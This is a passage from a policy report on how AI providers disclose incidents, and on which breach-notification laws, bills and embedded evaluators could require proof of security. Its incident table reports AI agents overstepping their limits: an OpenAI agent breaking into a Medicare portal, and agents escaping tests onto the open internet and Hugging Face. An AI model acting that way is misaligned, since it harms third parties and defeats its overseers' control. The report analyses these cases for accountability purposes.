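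Legal exposure also makes companies cautious about disclosure, though they seldom admit it. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore has written about how criminal and privacy laws might apply when an AI system gains unauthorized access to data, which matters to a company drafting its first email about an incident. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. Lawyers will prefer careful phrases such as "no evidence", and may want to finish an investigation before anyone writes to a victim. Anthropic's reports suggest that a company can be franker, since Anthropic described its own failures at length and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. The legal consequences of that frankness are not yet clear.

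On balance, a provider should tell the people it has harmed within days, even if it can say only what it saw and when. A short public notice can follow once the victim has fixed any weakness. The full account can take a few weeks, and the provider should let an outsider with access to the logs check it. Of the companies discussed here, Anthropic came closest to this approach in July 2026, though without the outside check. The law should decide whether providers can choose their own timetable.

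### The incidents side by side

| Incident and what failed | Who found it | Began | Fixed or stopped | Who was told, and when | Public account | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: caching bug showed users others' data | Users, then OpenAI | March 20, 2023, perhaps earlier | Within the week | Subscribers, within the week; no authority mentioned | OpenAI, March 24, 2023 | None mentioned |
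| DeepSeek: database without a password | Wiz | Unknown; logs from January 6, 2025 | Soon after Wiz's warning | DeepSeek, in January 2025 | Wiz, January 29, 2025 | Wiz found it, but couldn't see past access |
| Claude: three faults degraded answers | Users, then Anthropic | August 5, 2025 | September 2 to 16; later on Amazon's cloud | Customers, from early September | Anthropic, September 17, 2025 | None mentioned |
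| Mixpanel: intruder copied OpenAI's analytics data | Mixpanel | By November 9, 2025 | OpenAI dropped Mixpanel | Users, from about November 26 | OpenAI, November 26; corrected December 19, 2025 | None mentioned |
| TanStack: malicious code on two OpenAI staff devices | OpenAI | Not stated | New certificates; old ones to expire June 12, 2026 | Users, May 13 | OpenAI, May 13, 2026 | Unnamed forensics firm; no report published |
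| Medicare portal: OpenAI agent broke in | OpenAI, by August 12 | June 19, 2026 | Agency began repairs by September 14 | Agency, September 10; prime minister's office nine days later | Australian government, by September 24, 2026 | Tabled documents confirm the dates |
| Claude in security tests: internet left open by mistake | Anthropic, July 23 to 24 | April 2026 | Tests stopped July 23 | Two of three victims, by July 30 | Anthropic, July 30 and August 31, 2026 | METR review planned |
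| Hugging Face: OpenAI agents escaped a test | Others, before OpenAI noticed, according to iTnews' sources | July 2026 | Before OpenAI noticed, according to the same sources | FBI, before OpenAI noticed | OpenAI, July 21, 2026 | METR, August 2026 |

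## What laws and inspectors can require

In most of the incidents above, providers decided for themselves when to tell people. Several laws now set deadlines, and some also allow outside inspections. These laws fall into two groups that overlap little. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's rules for banks' technology suppliers protect customers' data. The EU's AI Act and the new state laws in California and New York aim mostly to prevent catastrophic harm, and their security requirements cover model weights. A company could comply with every law in the second group while keeping the hospital's prompts for years in a poorly secured database.

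The laws also differ in whether a company has to publish a security plan or show that its security works.

| Law | What it protects | Must the company publish a security plan? | Must it show that its security works? | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data | No | Yes, to customers and authorities | The customer, its auditor, a data protection authority |
| DORA (EU financial sector) | Financial firms' systems and data | No | Yes, through audits and tests | The financial firm, its auditor, its regulator |
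| EU AI Act, largest models | The public, and the weights | At most a summary | Yes, to the Commission's AI Office | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
| California's SB 53 | The public, and unreleased weights | Yes | No, but breaking the plan is an offense | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Yes | Much the same as SB 53 | A new state office takes reports; the attorney general can sue |

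### Customer data under the GDPR and DORA

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, both to organizations established in the EU and to foreign ones that offer services to people there. If a German hospital uses Claude, the hospital is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use patients' data. The company that runs the model is its processor. Under Article 28, the hospital may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of security. Their contract must require the processor to follow the hospital's documented instructions and to delete or return the data when the service ends. The processor must also supply the information the hospital needs to confirm compliance, and "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections".

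Read literally, Article 28 of the GDPR entitles every customer to send an inspector, which is unworkable for a large provider. If a provider had 10,000 European business customers and each sent one auditor for one day a year, about 40 auditors would arrive every working day, and each visit would bring another outsider close to other customers' data. Contracts therefore commonly offer a SOC 2 report first and reserve visits for special cases. But if the report doesn't cover the limit on how long the provider keeps data, a hospital using the service can still cite Article 28 and ask for better evidence.

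Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. It lists encryption and regular testing of security measures as examples, but doesn't mention attestation. As more companies sell attested AI services, an authority could argue that a provider handling medical records without attestation has fallen behind the state of the art. That would be a new argument, and a provider using three families of chip could reasonably object that attestation would cost too much.

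Data protection authorities can demand information and enter premises to examine equipment. Breaches of Articles 28, 32 and 33 of the GDPR carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing an authority access doubles these limits to €20 million or 4%.

Banks, insurers and investment firms have firmer rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025. It works mainly through their contracts with technology suppliers, which would include an AI company. Under Article 30, every contract must state the regions or countries where the supplier processes data, a detail Apple left open about Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access,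 inspection and audit", and require the supplier to take part in the firm's advanced penetration tests. Drafting a bank's emails with Claude probably doesn't count as a critical or important function, but using it to catch fraud probably does.

DORA's detailed rules let firms use certificates and third-party audit reports as evidence for critical functions, but not rely on them alone over time. A firm can start with a SOC 2 report, but someone eventually has to inspect the provider directly.

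DORA also lets EU authorities supervise a supplier directly if enough of the financial sector depends on it. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities could therefore inspect an Amazon data center that runs Claude but would not have the same direct power over Anthropic. A listed company that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, the maximum is about €550,000 a day, or €100 million in total. Authorities can't use this penalty to make a company follow their recommendations. A company that ignores a recommendation risks publicity, and national regulators can in the end make banks stop using it. Member states set the penalties for banks.

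### Model weights under the AI Act and the state laws

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It requires them to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure, test the model, and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

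"Adequately" is vague, but the Code of Practice makes parts of it specific. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way. Signatories must name the kinds of attacker they mean to withstand, including insiders. They must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and control who enters the buildings.

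The Code also calls for confidential computing in attested hardware, "when appropriate", to protect weights while a model is running. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring attestation. But its purpose is to prevent theft of the weights, and the company can satisfy it with a key server it runs itself, as in Anthropic's 2025 plan. The hospital would gain some protection but would still have nothing to check. Signatories can also substitute other measures that achieve the same objective.

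The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, receives the detailed reports, and the public gets summaries. If documents don't settle whether a company complies, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can include source code. The article doesn't mention entering a data center, so an inspector could learn much more about how the model behaves than about who can log in to the machines that run it.

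California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to follow the framework and making a materially false statement about following it.

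This rule would have changed the 2025 argument over whether Anthropic's security standard covered its cloud hosts, because under SB 53 Anthropic would have had to publicly justify a material change like its footnote about insiders. But the rule also encourages companies to be vague, because a promise to use "appropriate safeguards" is hard to break. A $1 million fine is also only 0.005% of a turnover of $20 billion, whereas the AI Act's maximum would be 3%.

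SB 53 does not provide for inspectors. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them. The nearest substitute is the law's protection for employees who report dangers, who may well know more than an outside inspector would. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design and disclose their own practices while enabling the government to verify their claims. The Carnegie Endowment report also concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. So far, California has relied on companies' claims about the security of their model weights more than it has verified them.

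New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million threshold, but its reporting deadline is shorter. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that companies should write and publish safety frameworks. That consensus does not yet cover the harder task of proving that companies follow them.

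### How quickly companies must report

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who tells whom | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach | Processor tells the customer | "Without undue delay" | As details emerge |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Breach likely to put people at risk | Customer tells the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | As details emerge |
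| DORA | Major technology incident | Financial firm tells its regulator | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first report, then a final one within a month |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Provider tells the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | None specified |
| Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Signatory tells the AI Office | 2 days | At least every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
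| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | Signatory tells the AI Office | 5 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | A death | Signatory tells the AI Office | 10 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Signatory tells the AI Office | 15 days | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | None specified |
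| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Developer tells a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None specified |
| HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Breach of unsecured patient records | AI company tells the hospital | No later than 60 days after discovery | As details emerge |

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline is the best known of these, and its effect is easy to overestimate. It applies to the hospital, and European regulators generally treat the hospital as aware of a breach only once its processor has told it. Suppose a cloud host finds an intruder on day 0 and takes five days to tell the AI company, which takes five to tell the software vendor, which takes five to tell the hospital. The hospital's 72 hours then run from day 15 to day 18. Each company might argue that its own five days were not an "undue" delay. A hospital can fix this at little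 expense by setting a notification deadline in hours in its contract with the vendor and requiring the vendor to get the same deadline from its own suppliers.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the breach-notification deadline from 72 to 96 hours and to require notice only of high-risk breaches. The proposal has apparently not become law.

DORA's timetable is tighter. If a bank learns of an outage at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies it as major at 3 p.m., its first report is due by 7 p.m. The bank would struggle to meet that deadline without a quick response from its AI provider, so banks have a reason to demand fast notice in their contracts, and other customers may benefit.

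The rules on which incidents must be reported leave larger gaps than the deadlines do. In California, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company would not have to report a spy who copied the weights and kept quiet, although the law requires it to publish how it prevents such theft. Under the Code of Practice, companies must report the same theft within five days.

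Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025 probably triggered none of these rules directly, since giving worse answers is not a personal data breach and nobody was hurt. A bank that depended on the answers might have had to report under DORA. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal caused no injury, so SB 53 would probably not have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to write to the agency. The Code lists cyberattacks among its breaches, but it may not have applied, because the agent was internal and the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

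Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July to improve how the US tracks AI security and safety incidents.

All the clocks also start when somebody notices. A company that keeps poor records, or doesn't search them, may have nothing to report.

### Three bills in Congress

No US federal statute sets security duties specifically for frontier AI developers. The most developed proposal began in June 2026 as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and became the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which vary with a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee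 this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

The main dispute was over state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do net harm because it would override so many state AI laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal law helps only if it replaces the states' rules, since a patchwork is costly and confusing. Londono has a point about duplicated paperwork, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act are already similar, and a company that can report in New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day deadline.

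*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, early December 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who examines the models | What the government could do | Support |
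|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Trahan; Obernolte is not formally on the new version |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Require approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release, limit how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats and one Republican |

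The SAFE AI Act would go furthest toward inspection, by having government staff work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, even internal deployment. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would have covered the break-ins of 2026. The sponsors released an outline on November 19 and draft text on December 2. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her argument that "no industry gets to police itself". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said more mildly that companies should be able to show that they have done their homework.

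Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Even if Congress had passed the bill the week it appeared, the evaluators would have started around June 2028.

Government evaluators also need money and skills. The office of Representative Trahan wrote in its FAQ on the June draft (2026) that the draft would raise funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, from $15 million to $100 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for regulation, warned that any check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. It also noted that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than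 a private assessment industry built from scratch. Divided across five labs, CAISI's current budget is $3 million per lab and the proposed budget is $20 million per lab.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which a spokesperson said requires independent evaluation and "a robust security program" (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim found the leaked text much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the bill might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

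All three bills are about what models can do, according to their sponsors and to Hashim and colleagues. They might bring inspectors close to the servers, but Congress probably won't soon require providers to prove to a hospital how long they keep its prompts.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside evaluators already work inside an AI company at its invitation. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

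OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations, METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and the commercial company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
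|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Can the company stop a report? | No | They publish independently |
| Can it redact? | Yes, narrowly | Yes, confidential information |
| Can it delay? | No such right mentioned | It can request a delay |
| Are serving systems in scope? | Probably not as a subject in themselves | Probably not |

The last row is an inference from what these organizations do. METR measures dangerous abilities and has investigated how agents misbehave. Apollo Research looks for deception by models, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to understand what happens inside models. Unlike Trail of Bits and NCC Group, none of them is known for testing cloud servers. Neither AI company presented the arrangement as a check on its promises about customers' data. METR's staff might come across a retention problem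 at Anthropic while doing other work, but the hospital shouldn't take their presence as assurance that nobody keeps its prompts.

The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank examiner has legal powers, and the bank can't edit the examiner's findings or end the visit. Anthropic could presumably withdraw METR's access, though that would look terrible. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so METR's arrangement may be better for outsiders who want to know what was found.

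A company with the power to redact "confidential information" can decide for itself how much that covers. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets or security details from the documents they publish themselves, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI and Anthropic could promise the same for assessors' reports. Requests to delay a report need similar disclosure, because an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to agree to them. The final report could easily list the date of each request.

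The White House has meanwhile obtained a weaker promise from more companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor, form internal safety teams and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House published the dates on December 3, which left four weeks to choose an auditor. A company that wanted a careful examination would need longer than that just to agree on what the auditor should examine.

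### Should the law demand proof?

One argument for legal requirements is that voluntary arrangements cover so little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and that audits should be mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). Their letter was about dangerous models, but the point applies at least as well to customer data, because most providers give no outsider access except an auditor they pay.

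Competition is a second reason for a law, and a more persuasive one than general distrust of companies. Anthropic worried about losing business over its retention rule, and attestation has the same problem. The first provider to rebuild its servers pays for the work and has slower repairs, while its rivals keep selling promises that sound the same to most buyers. If a law required the same proof from every large provider, none would lose customers by supplying it.

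Requiring a company to prove something also creates records. If a company had to show an inspector each year how it tests deletion, it would have to run the test and record the results.

Cost is a good objection to applying such a duty to everyone. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on Meta's system. At an assumed $2,500 a day, a review of that size costs $287,500, which is 0.06% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and nearly 6% for a start-up with $5 million. A threshold like that spares small companies the cost, but it also leaves out the young application firm between the hospital and the model, which is often where security is weakest. If the GDPR applies, that firm's customers still have their rights under Article 28.

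Secrecy is a weaker objection to inspection, because regulators already handle banks' secrets. It is a reason to keep some findings from the public, but not from inspectors.

Box-ticking is a serious concern. Compliance markets tend to reward the auditors who approve clients fastest, as the complaints about rushed SOC reports showed, and a legal mandate would bring in more buyers who only want the certificate. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backs independent verification, in support of the FRONTIER Act. Freedman argues that rules written into law can't keep up, but that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, can. Without real accountability, verifiers will compete on leniency. A verifier would have a reason to be strict if it lost its license when a client's certified promise turned out to be false.

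Freedman is right about frozen rules. Suppose a law passed in the summer of 2025 had accepted a valid report from an Intel or AMD chip as proof that a cloud host couldn't read customers' data. The TEE.fail attack would have undercut that law by October. A law could instead name the claim, such as "no employee of the operator can read a request", and require the company to show how it supports that claim against current attacks. This would give inspectors more discretion and companies less certainty.

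Inspectors also create a security risk. A few people who knew the weak points of all five leading labs would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service, and the evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would be such a group. To limit that risk, they could read sensitive material on the company's premises and take no copies, although DORA lets auditors copy documents that are critical to a supplier's operations. Customers abroad might also object to the inspectors. A German hospital, for example, might not want US government staff working inside the company that processes its patients' records.

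Technical proof helps with that fear in a way that more inspection can't. If a serving system keeps out the company's own administrators, it also keeps out an inspector with the same access. The inspector can then examine the design, the code and the building without being able to read any requests.
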